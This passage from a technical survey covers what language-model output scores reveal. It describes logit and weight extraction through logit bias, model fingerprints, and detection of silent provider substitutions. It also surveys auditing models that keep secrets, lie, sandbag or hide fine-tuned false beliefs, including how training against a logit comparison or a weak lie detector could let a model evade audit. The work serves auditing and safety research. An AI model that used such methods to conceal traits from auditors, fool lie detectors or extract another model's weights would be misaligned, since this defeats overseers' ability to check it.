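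Adding 2 to the first token's logit and 4.3 to the second's gives the second model 97 and 97.3, so it chooses the second token. The first model gets 101 and 101.3 but has to store both as 101, so it chooses the first token if its rule for ties favours that one. The models then make different choices, although no list of probabilities could have distinguished them.

Real systems typically add biases in a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits of precision, where the rounding step doubles at every power of two. By testing where ties begin, an observer can find how much bias takes a logit to the nearest power of two, and so calculate the logit itself. Chen and Gong proved that 52 requests, including the two that select the tokens, are enough to recover two logits exactly.

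The proof requires the logits to be identical, to the last bit, every time the observer sends the prompt. The system must add each bias in a single rounded step, always choose the highest-scoring token and break ties in a fixed order. The observer must also know how the system does its arithmetic and the logits' approximate range, and the permitted biases must be large enough to reach a boundary.

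The method depends heavily on knowing the range of the logits. Chen and Gong tested 11 open models on 64 prompts each, choosing one range per model from the true logits for eight other prompts. In 504 of the 704 cases, the logits were within the assumed range, and the method recovered them all exactly. In the other 200, it gave 103 wrong answers and no answer 97 times. When the researchers searched many ranges on saved logits, compared the results and tried other tokens where necessary, they recovered 632 of the 704 with no wrong answers. The remaining 72 needed biases larger than the limit of 100.

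The method also worked on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, run through vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used serving programs. With two ranges to search, it recovered logits for all 128 test prompts on each program, using just under 120 requests per prompt on average.

The researchers ran these tests on servers they controlled, where they could keep conditions constant. When they processed the same prompts in batches of different sizes, the logits changed by up to five rounding steps, and the recovered values differed between batch sizes for 15 of 16 prompts. A busy commercial service may process a prompt alongside a different number of others each time, which would break the requirement that the logits stay identical. Nobody has measured how many commercial services leak in this way.

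The absolute level of the logits helps someone extract the last layer because it reveals a property that the softmax hides. For instance, it distinguishes the head (1, 2, −1) from (2, 3, 0), which gives logits at a different level. Chen and Gong demonstrated this on a tiny model with 512 tokens and 64 hidden numbers. They recovered its head from token choices alone, up to the usual unknown matrix $G$, with a typical error of about one millionth. Without the absolute levels, the error was 0.19.

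The absolute levels accounted for about 2% of the roughly 14,300 token choices the extraction required per prompt. The rest went to the differences between logits, which older methods could already recover. The new channel therefore completes an extraction but does little to make it practical, especially for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is about 200 times larger than the one in this test.

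A system can close the channel by subtracting the highest logit from all the others before it adds any bias. Two sets of logits that differ only in level then become identical before the rounding that would distinguish them. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed all 2,578 differences in token choice that they had produced by shifting the logits. Subtracting the highest value after adding the biases removed none of them, because the rounding had already happened.

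## Using output scores to identify a model and detect changes

The output subspace that exposes part of a model's last layer also differs from one model to the next, so customers can use it to check whether an interface is serving the advertised model and whether that model has changed since they last checked.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the first question as a statistical test. The auditor starts by assuming that the provider is honest, so that for every prompt $x$ of interest

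$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$$

To check whether an interface serves the advertised model, an auditor assumes that the interface's replies have the same distribution as the model's, then looks for evidence that they differ. This requires a trustworthy reference, such as a local copy of an open model. Checking whether the model has changed since last week requires only a record of earlier outputs, so customers can do this for closed models too.

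Providers have reasons to change the model they serve, since a smaller model, or one with less precisely stored weights, costs less to run. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on the interface is the one in the company's safety evaluations. Providers can also change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, while the model behind that name has gone through several versions.

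*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "version drift" for a change in how a provider delivers the same model, and "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model. Output scores can shift in both cases, so detecting a change is easier than identifying its cause.

### Watermarks, planted fingerprints and natural signatures

A watermark is a pattern that a provider adds to text while generating it, for instance by using a fixed rule to restrict each token to part of the vocabulary. Each token provides only a little evidence of the watermark, so detecting it requires a fairly long text.

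A planted fingerprint is a response that a developer trains into a model's weights. In *UTF* (2024), the developer trains the model to answer a secret input with a particular output, then tries that input on any model that looks like a stolen copy. The fingerprint should survive further training, because a thief may fine-tune the copy.

A natural signature follows from the structure of the network, so nobody has to add it. The checker can often find it in the scores for a single token without knowing the prompt. But it is specific to the exact last-layer weights, so even small changes to them erase it. This makes natural signatures a good way to detect changes to the last layer, but poor evidence of who owns a modified copy.

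### The subspace signature

To check whether a model with the output head $W$ could have produced the logits $s$, the auditor finds the hidden state that comes closest to producing them and measures the remaining gap:

$$\text{distance} = \min_{x} \lVert s - Wx \rVert$$

In the three-token model with the head (1, 2, −1), the output (2, 4, −2) is at distance zero from the line spanned by the head. If an update changes the last weight to −0.9, a hidden number of 2 gives (2, 4, −1.8), which is 0.18 away from the old line. If the interface returns log-probabilities instead of logits, the auditor adds a column of ones to $W$ to allow for the unknown offset. An auditor who doesn't have $W$ can use a collection of the model's earlier outputs, which span the same subspace.

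Finlayson and colleagues (2024) tried this on Pythia 70M, whose developers published copies of the model saved throughout its training. The researchers took one output from the copy saved at step 120,000 and measured how far it was from the subspaces of other copies and of similar models. The output lay only in the subspace of the copy that produced it, and not in those of the copies saved just before and after. An output can fit two models only if it lies in the intersection of their subspaces, which has fewer dimensions than either subspace when the two are different and of equal size.

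The subspace check needs more scores than there are numbers in the model's hidden vector. Pythia 70M's hidden vector has 512 numbers, so the model can normally match any 512 scores exactly, and evidence begins with the 513th. The 20 scores in a typical top-k list would fit almost any model. Cai and colleagues considered the check and judged it impractical because no well-known provider returns the full list of scores.

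### Reading an update from the outputs

An auditor who can get enough scores can repeat the prompts later and compare both the logits and the subspace. Finlayson and colleagues suggest interpreting the results as follows.

| Logits for the same prompts | Output subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
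| Changed | Changed by a low-rank update | LoRA fine-tuning |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

These interpretations follow from the mathematics, but the Pythia test directly supports only the last one. The last row should also include a switch to a completely different model, which would change the subspace too. The LoRA row applies only if the developer used LoRA on the output head. LoRA updates confined to earlier layers would leave the subspace unchanged, so they would look like a new hidden prompt. Finlayson and colleagues left it to others to find an efficient way to recognise a low-rank change.

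Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, offer a partial solution for an owner who suspects that a model is a fine-tuned copy stolen from them. They count the dimensions that the owner's subspace and the suspect model's outputs span together. A LoRA update of rank $r$ to an output head with $d$ hidden numbers can raise this count from $d$ to at most $d + r$. For Google's Gemma model, with 2,048 hidden numbers, an update of rank 64 gives at most 2,112 dimensions, while two unrelated models of that size could span 4,096. Yang and Wu report that the method withstands LoRA fine-tuning.

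Without such an extension, the subspace test is one-sided. Suppose a company secretly sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. If the company's outputs fit that model's subspace, this is strong evidence that it is using the model, because two separately trained heads are very unlikely to match. But the company could still be using the model if the outputs don't fit, since a little fine-tuning of the head would be enough to avoid detection.

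A customer can check whether a host serves the promised model by testing whether its output scores fit that model. A clear mismatch shows that the output head is not the promised one, but a match does not verify the rest of the network. Hosts that reduce the precision of a model's weights generally leave the output head unchanged, as Finlayson and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, so one of the easiest substitutions would pass the test. A dishonest host could even run a different model and adjust its scores to fit, because anyone who can collect enough outputs from the promised model can learn the subspace its scores occupy.

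### The ellipse signature

Normalisation gives every hidden state nearly the same length, so a model's outputs lie on an ellipse. The 2025 paper proposes this ellipse as a signature that is much harder to copy.

Suppose a model has two hidden numbers and always scales them to a length of 1. Its first logit is twice the first hidden number, its second is the second hidden number, and its third is the sum of the other two. The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) gives the logits (1.2, 0.8, 2.0). A forger who has worked out the subspace knows that the third logit must be the sum of the others, and submits (1.2, 0.5, 1.7). These logits pass the subspace test, but a checker who knows the head can calculate the hidden state (0.6, 0.5) from them and reject the output because that state has a length of about 0.78 instead of 1.

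Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, in effect forging the subspace signature. Each model's outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the copy saved just before it.

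The checker needs the complete scores for one token and the weights of the last layer, including those of the normalisation step, but not the prompt or the other layers. Finlayson and colleagues compare this check to message authentication in cryptography, where two parties share a secret key and use it to verify each other's messages. They imagine a law requiring providers to give their ellipse to a third party. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the reply's scores. The third party would have to be trustworthy, because anyone with the ellipse can also forge outputs.

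Even without the ellipse, a forger could save genuine outputs from many requests and arrange them so that their top tokens form a text the model never wrote. Each list of scores would pass the test. One defence is to keep a record of every output, which would be expensive. Another is to reconstruct the preceding text from each list of scores, with methods like those for recovering prompts, and check that the outputs come from the same text.

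The signature's resistance to forgery depends on how hard it is to find the ellipse. For a model with 8,192 hidden numbers, a forger would need about 33.6 million complete outputs, which would cost more than $16 million at prices similar to GPT-4 Turbo's. The forger would still have to fit the ellipse to them. This protection is far from a cryptographic guarantee, because the difficulty grows only as a power of the model's size and nobody has ruled out a shortcut. It doesn't apply to open models, since their last layers are public.

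### The ranking signature

In their June 2026 paper on token rankings, Finlayson and colleagues also used the rankings as a signature. For example, take the three-token model with the head (1, 2, −1). If the hidden number is positive, the second token ranks highest, then the first, then the third. If it is negative, the third token ranks highest, then the first, then the second. No prompt can make this model produce any of the other four orders.

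Larger models have more possible rankings, but these are a tiny share of all the ways to order the vocabulary. For a random output head with seven tokens and three hidden numbers, 352 of the 5,040 orders are possible, or 7%. To check a ranking, the auditor uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for a hidden state that would produce it. This requires the output head but not the prompt. If someone publishes supposedly leaked weights of a commercial model, a few rankings from the real interface can show that the weights are fake. If the rankings fit, the person probably has the real output head, although the test doesn't check the other layers.

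The signature is extremely sensitive to changes in the model's weights. The researchers took 100 complete rankings from a copy of Pythia 70M saved late in training, then trained that copy for one more step, which changed no weight by more than 0.00012. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings. Storing the weights at lower precision also changed the signature completely.

A partial ranking of tokens can identify a model, but it has to be long. When the rankings covered the top 370 tokens, a sister model trained on slightly different data could not have produced half of the 100 rankings. In one test on the much larger Olmo 3 8B, the ranking had to include 2,481 tokens to rule out the instruction-tuned version. Since an estimate of Pythia 70M's last layer becomes informative only beyond about 16,000 tokens, a provider could choose a length that identifies the model without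 revealing its weights. Finlayson and colleagues suggest showing as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions.

They also prove that constructing a head that can produce a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, even when the head has only two hidden numbers. In a small experiment, they tried to imitate a random head with 128 tokens and 64 hidden numbers by fitting a new one to its rankings. The fitting usually failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48, it succeeded in three of five attempts, but none of the resulting heads could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original head.

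The proof is weaker than the word "unforgeable" in the 2026 paper's title suggests. It concerns only the hardest cases, and nobody knows how hard typical ones are. It also covers only forging weights. To pass off one fake output, a forger needs only one ranking that the real head could produce, and finding one might be possible without reconstructing the head. The paper acknowledges that whether this is possible is an open question for both the ranking and the ellipse signatures, and that the earlier work on ellipses also showed only that the ellipse is hard to recover.

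### Tracking a single token over time

All three signatures require scores for far more tokens than interfaces usually show. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a customer who only wants to detect a change needs far fewer. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.

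A single comparison would produce false alarms, because changes in batching and hardware alter the scores slightly even when the model stays the same. The researchers therefore treat each score as a noisy measurement and compare averages. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the earlier and later samples, and $n$ is the number of tokens seen, the test statistic is

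$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test checks whether $S$ is unusually large by shuffling the samples between the two groups many times and counting how often chance alone produces a difference at least that big. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the method gives it the lowest score in that list.

The method was tested on 290 modified versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning, adding random noise to the weights or pruning. The AUC here measures how well a test distinguishes modified models from the original. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), one of the two text-based methods in the comparison, measures how far two sets of replies differ, token by token.

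| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Scores for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Tracking is far cheaper, but its overall advantage over the algebra test is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra test). Tracking was clearly better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra test was reliable only when about 6% were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. Tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, probably because it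 changes the weights so little. In one small model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints, each an address where a provider serves one model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable.

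These are only suspected changes because the researchers had no way to confirm them. They counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations, so random variation is unlikely to explain them, but new hardware or software can also cause a jump. In one case, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a minor change to the tokeniser. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Nebius, one of the two that replied, added that it makes changes regularly.

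Scores are not essential for this kind of monitoring. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by $\delta$, then, ignoring all other tokens, the model chooses the first with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\delta/T)}$$

With an exact tie, $p$ is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small update raises $\delta$ to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises only to 51%, a change that would take thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%, so the second token almost disappears from the replies.

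Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding makes them common enough that the researchers found usable prompts on about three quarters of 131 endpoints. On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, the method reached an AUC of 0.90, close to the accuracy of log-probability tracking, and cost $2.20 a year. Over 23 days it flagged 8 of 53 live endpoints. The public changelog of the host Together AI independently confirms one of these changes, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

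### Substitutions that the tests miss

Detecting a change doesn't help if the provider has served the wrong model from the start. Cai and colleagues tested several ways to catch such a substitution, and most failed when the substitute was a quantised copy of the right model, which stores the weights less precisely.

Earlier work found that classifiers that recognise a model by its writing style can tell model families apart with about 98% accuracy. On quantised copies of four models, they were 48% to 52% accurate, no better than guessing. Standard benchmark scores were also too close to be useful. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on general knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. When asked to identify themselves, the models gave their family and developer but not their size or precision, and an instruction to claim to be Llama often overrode those answers.

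Model Equality Testing could detect quantisation in the larger models if the provider used the quantised copy for every request. When the provider used it for only 20% of requests, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is also its false positive rate. Chauvin and colleagues describe a real problem of similar scale, in which bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded the replies to as many as 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

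A provider can also recognise likely audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. This would defeat any test with fixed prompts, including log-probability tracking if the provider noticed a customer sending "x" every hour.

Cai and colleagues considered log-probabilities the strongest evidence available from software. However, their experiment measured only how much an unchanged model's scores vary between graphics processors and software versions, not how often the scores would expose a substitute. The scores varied too much for an auditor to simply check whether they were equal. Averaging over repeated requests reduces the noise within one service but can't remove a constant difference between scores from the provider's equipment and the auditor's.

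Auditors with a copy of an open model can compute scores themselves instead of relying on the provider's. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the auditor generates about 100 replies locally, scores them and one reply from the interface with the local model, and notes where the interface's reply ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses local scores to look for providers that substitute another model for only some requests. It also points out that honest hosts choose their own temperature, system prompt and software, often without documenting them, so a difference from one reference copy does not prove substitution.

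Cai and colleagues consider hardware more promising. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can produce signed proof of which program and weights it is running. In their test with a small Llama model, using one reduced tokens generated per second by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. The customer then relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word, but the provider must agree to install the system.

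## Using output scores to find what a model conceals

The tests in the previous section can show that a model has changed, but not what it now does differently. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something wants to find the secret, the false statement or the new preference itself. Output scores might help because training that controls what a model writes may leave traces in the scores of tokens it doesn't write.

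Researchers study several kinds of concealment.

- A secret is information that a model uses but denies having, because someone trained it to.
- Unstated knowledge is a fact that a model can recognise as correct but doesn't produce, although nobody trained it to hide anything.
- A lie, in most of this research, is a false statement from a model that gives the correct answer when asked neutrally.
- A hidden trait is a preference or habit that a model acquired in fine-tuning and that its replies rarely show.

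### Secrets a model was trained to keep

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The Side Constraint model receives an extra instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and follows the instruction without revealing it. The User Gender model answers as if the user were a woman, or a man in a second version, but denies knowing the user's gender.

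A smaller language model served as the auditor. It received one prompt and one reply, plus whatever a given method had extracted, and guessed the secret. The table shows the results for prompts that asked for the secret directly. The figures for Taboo and User Gender are percentages of correct guesses, and those for Side Constraint are scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

| What the auditor received besides the prompt and reply | Taboo | Side Constraint | User Gender |
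|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Top tokens from the logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Best result from any other reading of the internal state | 2.9 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| The model's continuation of "My secret is:" | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| The model's continuation of a user's turn that begins to state the secret | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Simple text tricks worked much better than the logit lens on two of the models, and no method worked well on the third. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret English word in the Taboo model, but asking for the word in another language helped.

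The lens did better on ordinary requests for a hint, where it raised the auditor's success on Taboo from 42% to 84%. When the researchers took the lens's tokens from the original model instead, success fell to 19%, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. The scores are computed from the hidden state, so they can't reveal a secret that isn't there. An auditor should therefore collect scores while the model is doing something that requires the secret.

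These experiments applied the output head to middle layers, so they don't show how much the final scores would have revealed. They also used artificial secrets. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) studied Chinese models that give false or evasive answers because of censorship. Text methods did well here too, and removing the usual chat formatting and showing the model a few example answers were among the most reliable ways to get true answers. Asking the censored model to judge its own replies detected false answers almost as well as asking an uncensored model.

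### Facts a model can recognise but does not state

Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with methods that use output scores. The best of these methods in every test was to ask the model whether a proposed answer was correct and take the probability it gave to "True" as the score.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. But when the researchers proposed "Volvo Buses", the model gave "True" a probability of 0.98, which showed support for the correct answer that the original scores did not. "BMW Group" also got 0.98, however, and only the probe scored every correct answer above every wrong one.

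Such a score is better for confirming an answer that an auditor already suspects than for finding one, because someone has to propose the right answer first. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers that Gekhman and colleagues sampled from the model was correct. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe's highest-scoring answer was right 32.0% of the time.

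### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a lie detector that can be used without knowing whether the suspicious statement is true. The tester asks 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, each from the point in the conversation just after the statement. Some questions mention lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Others are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The rest have no right answer, like "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"

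For question $j$, let $x_j = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$. The detector is a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b - \sum_j w_j x_j\right)}$$

with weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$ fitted to replies from GPT-3.5, half of them lies that the researchers had requested. A simpler version replaces each $x_j$ with the yes or no that the model would write.

The scores usually worked better than the written answers. A lie can change the relative scores of yes and no without changing which is higher. The researchers tested both methods on role-plays in which the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a breed of dog with health problems. Using only the questions without a right answer, the detector separated lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.62 for written answers and 0.81 for scores. On models instructed to lie about a single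 topic, the AUC was 0.55 for written answers and 0.99 for scores.

The detector also worked on models it had not been trained on, including versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie, where its AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But its errors suggest that it detects a readiness to lie rather than the lie itself. It gave false alarms on models that had been told to lie but had not yet answered anything, and it missed lies when the model had been told to be truthful from then on. Its output also correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next replies. Some experiments needed their own threshold for calling a reply a lie, and setting one requires labelled examples.

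Later tests were much less encouraging. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, objected that a model fine-tuned to say something false may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. They trained 13 reasoning models with hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English, and kept only replies in which the model denied the behaviour while its written reasoning showed knowledge of it. They fitted a new unrelated-questions detector for each model and set its threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

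| Detector | Balanced accuracy on requested lies | Balanced accuracy on trained liars |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions, using scores | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on hidden states, trained on other statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on hidden states after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On the trained liars, the unrelated-questions detector did no better than chance when its threshold was set to keep false alarms rare. Its AUC fell less sharply, from 0.93 to 0.62, so lies still tended to get slightly higher scores than honest replies. The detector also did poorly without fine-tuning, when Cooney and colleagues instructed a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the researchers had chosen replies whose reasoning revealed the lie.

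The same detector was a baseline in a July 2026 lie-detection contest that used three model families and two datasets. It averaged an AUC of 0.567 and a balanced accuracy of 0.512, according to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*. One of EleutherAI's two entries mostly had a small language model fact-check the replies, and it reached an AUC of 0.926. The other also showed the suspect model the conversation, asked it whether the reply had been honest, and measured its relative preference for "no" over "yes". Adding this score, and a probe for some cases, raised the AUC to 0.945. The suspect's own scores therefore added little to fact-checking the text, at least for lies that can be fact-checked.

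Training a detector on more lies doesn't solve the problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "did you lie?" with a single token (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026). The AUC reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone. The labels are uncertain, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

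A detector also has to avoid flagging benign models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors tried to identify models that underperform on purpose, reports that these models admitted to "being deceptive" no more often than benign ones did. Some of them corrected their mistakes when asked to check an answer, but so did the benign models.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

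The methods described so far all start with a suspicious reply or a known kind of secret, but an auditor of a newly fine-tuned model may have neither. The argument for auditing such a model through its output scores has three premises.

1. The trait changes the scores, even on text that has nothing to do with it.
2. An auditor can interpret the change without knowing the trait beforehand.
3. The change would still be there if someone had trained the model to pass the audit.

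Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, tested the first two by running a fine-tuned model and its base model on the same ordinary web text. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary and each context $x$, they computed

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the logit of token $v$. They did this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, listed the 100 tokens whose logits had risen most at each position, and ranked tokens by how many of these lists they appeared in.

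Suppose that in a text about trains, fine-tuning raises the logit for "station" from 12.0 to 12.1 and the logit for "chocolate" from 1.0 to 3.0. The model still writes "station", but the logit for "chocolate" has risen more. One such rise could be noise. But if fine-tuning had raised logits at random, a given token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear in only about 0.1% of the lists, so a token that appears in 10% of them stands out.

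Log-probabilities would work as well as logits, because they differ from logits only by an offset common to all tokens, which doesn't affect the ranking. But the method needs the base model and scores for nearly the whole vocabulary, since "chocolate" would not be among the top 20 tokens in a text about trains.

The first premise holds up well. One of the models was a student from the subliminal-learning experiments, which had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers. On unrelated web text, "cats" appeared in 11.7% of the lists of high-scoring tokens, "kitten" in 9.9% and "pet" in 8.2%. An auditor could probably guess the trait from these words. However, the second-ranked token was ";base", a fragment of computer code, and several others were equally meaningless.

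Kocher and colleagues also compared their method with the activation difference lens from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which looks for relevant tokens in the average difference between the two models' hidden states. They tested both methods on models trained on false facts about baking cakes, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text to dilute the signal. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every level of dilution. The language model that judged relevance had a description of the training topic, so this result shows only that someone who already knows the topic would recognise it in the tokens. A second test is better evidence for the second premise, because an auditing agent based on GPT-5 had to work out the topic for itself. It did better with the tokens from Diff Mining than with those from the activation difference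 lens.

A harder case than the single topic of cake baking was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. On web text, two forms of "AI" each appeared in about 60% of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 14.9% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. Kocher and colleagues matched the top tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

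That fraction overstates what an auditor would learn. The token "Kotlin" identifies only the language, while the belief behind it is that reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. The researchers also had the list of beliefs when they made the matches. They matched "Tech", for example, to a belief that reward models favour replies urging users to keep up with technology. With 52 beliefs to choose from, some matches would occur by chance, and the one-third figure counts only hits, not false leads. A control would apply the same matching to tokens from a model fine-tuned on harmless data. In several of the cake models, adding ordinary web text to the training data created false leads by raising the scores of pornographic words.

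The choice of text also affects which tokens score highest. One belief was that reward models favour Spanish replies that contain a colour word. With multilingual text, "color" was the top token and "verde" was close behind, but neither was among the leading tokens with English web text. Grade-school maths problems brought up "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor can try many kinds of text without knowing the trait, but can easily miss a trait that depends on an unusual context.

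Fine-tuning can also add several traits at once. To separate them, the researchers grouped tokens whose logits tended to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group consisted mostly of baking words and another mostly of programming words. A third contained fragments in capital letters, which the researchers traced to headings in the training documents, so the groups reflected the format of the training data as well as its subject.

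### Unlearned content in low-ranked tokens

Diff Mining looks for tokens whose logits rise. Unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model forget something, often works by lowering tokens' logits, which leaves open whether the content can still be found among the lower-ranked tokens.

The simplest method trains the model to give the sensitive token $t$ a lower probability. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) shows why this may not be enough. If training lowers only the logit of $t$, the other tokens keep their probabilities relative to one another. As the probability of $t$ approaches zero, that of the runner-up $s$ becomes

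$$p'_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

Suppose the sensitive word has a probability of 0.90 and a synonym has 0.06. After unlearning, the synonym's probability rises to 0.06/0.10, or 0.60, and the model outputs the same fact in a different word.

In real training, lowering $\log p_t$ by gradient descent also raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability, which favours the synonym even more. But all the logits come from one hidden state, so a change that lowers the sensitive word's logit may also lower the logits of words with similar output weights. A concept could therefore survive training, but whether it did has to be measured.

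Standard tests can miss content that survives unlearning because they look only at the model's most likely answer. *Leak@k* (2025) argues for sampling many answers instead, and reports that unlearned content returns when this is done. A single unlikely token can be enough to bring it back. In one example, sampling the sensitive token "1" made the model much more confident about the sensitive tokens that followed, such as "3" and "years". If the first sensitive token has a probability of 2%, the model's most likely answer will never contain it, but at least one of 100 sampled answers will start with it 87% of the time. Someone who can see the output scores might find the token in a single request.

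Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares the logits of an original model with those of two unlearned versions on a question from a test of hazardous knowledge. One method had lowered the logits for the answers A, B, C and D to similarly low values. When the four letters are nearly tied, a wrong choice is weak evidence that the model can no longer give the answer in its own words. In the study, methods with the same multiple-choice score could differ significantly on open questions.

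A sensitive token can still rank fairly high after successful unlearning, because a model never trained on the fact would also give some probability to a plausible guess. The right comparison is a model trained without the content, which is expensive to make for a large model but feasible for a small one.

### Models trained to pass the audit

A comparison of scores can still reveal something a model was trained to hide in its text. The model with 52 false beliefs had learned to deny them but still produced "chocolate". Kocher and colleagues also examined a model trained never to write its secret word, "smile". The word was not among the top 20 tokens, but "selfies" appeared in 52% of the lists and "emojis" in 43%.

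However, both models learned to withstand questions, not a comparison of logits. A developer who expected the comparison could add a training penalty for any difference from the base model's scores on ordinary web text. A model can prefer chocolate in recipes without giving "chocolate" a higher score in an article about trains, so the penalty could remove the evidence and leave the preference intact. A developer could likewise train the age classifier that secretly encoded race to pass an entropy test and still reveal race.

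Evidence from lie detectors supports this. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* used a lie detector to help label the replies that a model learned from, then tested whether the model became honest or learned to fool the detector. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) reports that training with accurate detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models, while training with poor ones made more than 80% of replies deceptive. The unrelated-questions detector was weak on trained liars, so training a model against it would be risky.

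The third premise is therefore the weakest of the three. A direct test would be to retrain the model with 52 false beliefs while penalizing changes to its logits, confirm that it still acts on those beliefs, and count how many an auditor could find.

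## Whether leaking outputs threaten deployed models

Whatever an auditor can learn from a model's output scores, a competitor or a thief who sees the same scores can learn too. The leak is a threat only if five things are true together:

1. The attacker can see the scores, or can estimate them by sampling many replies.
2. The scores contain the information.
3. The attacker has a way to decode it.
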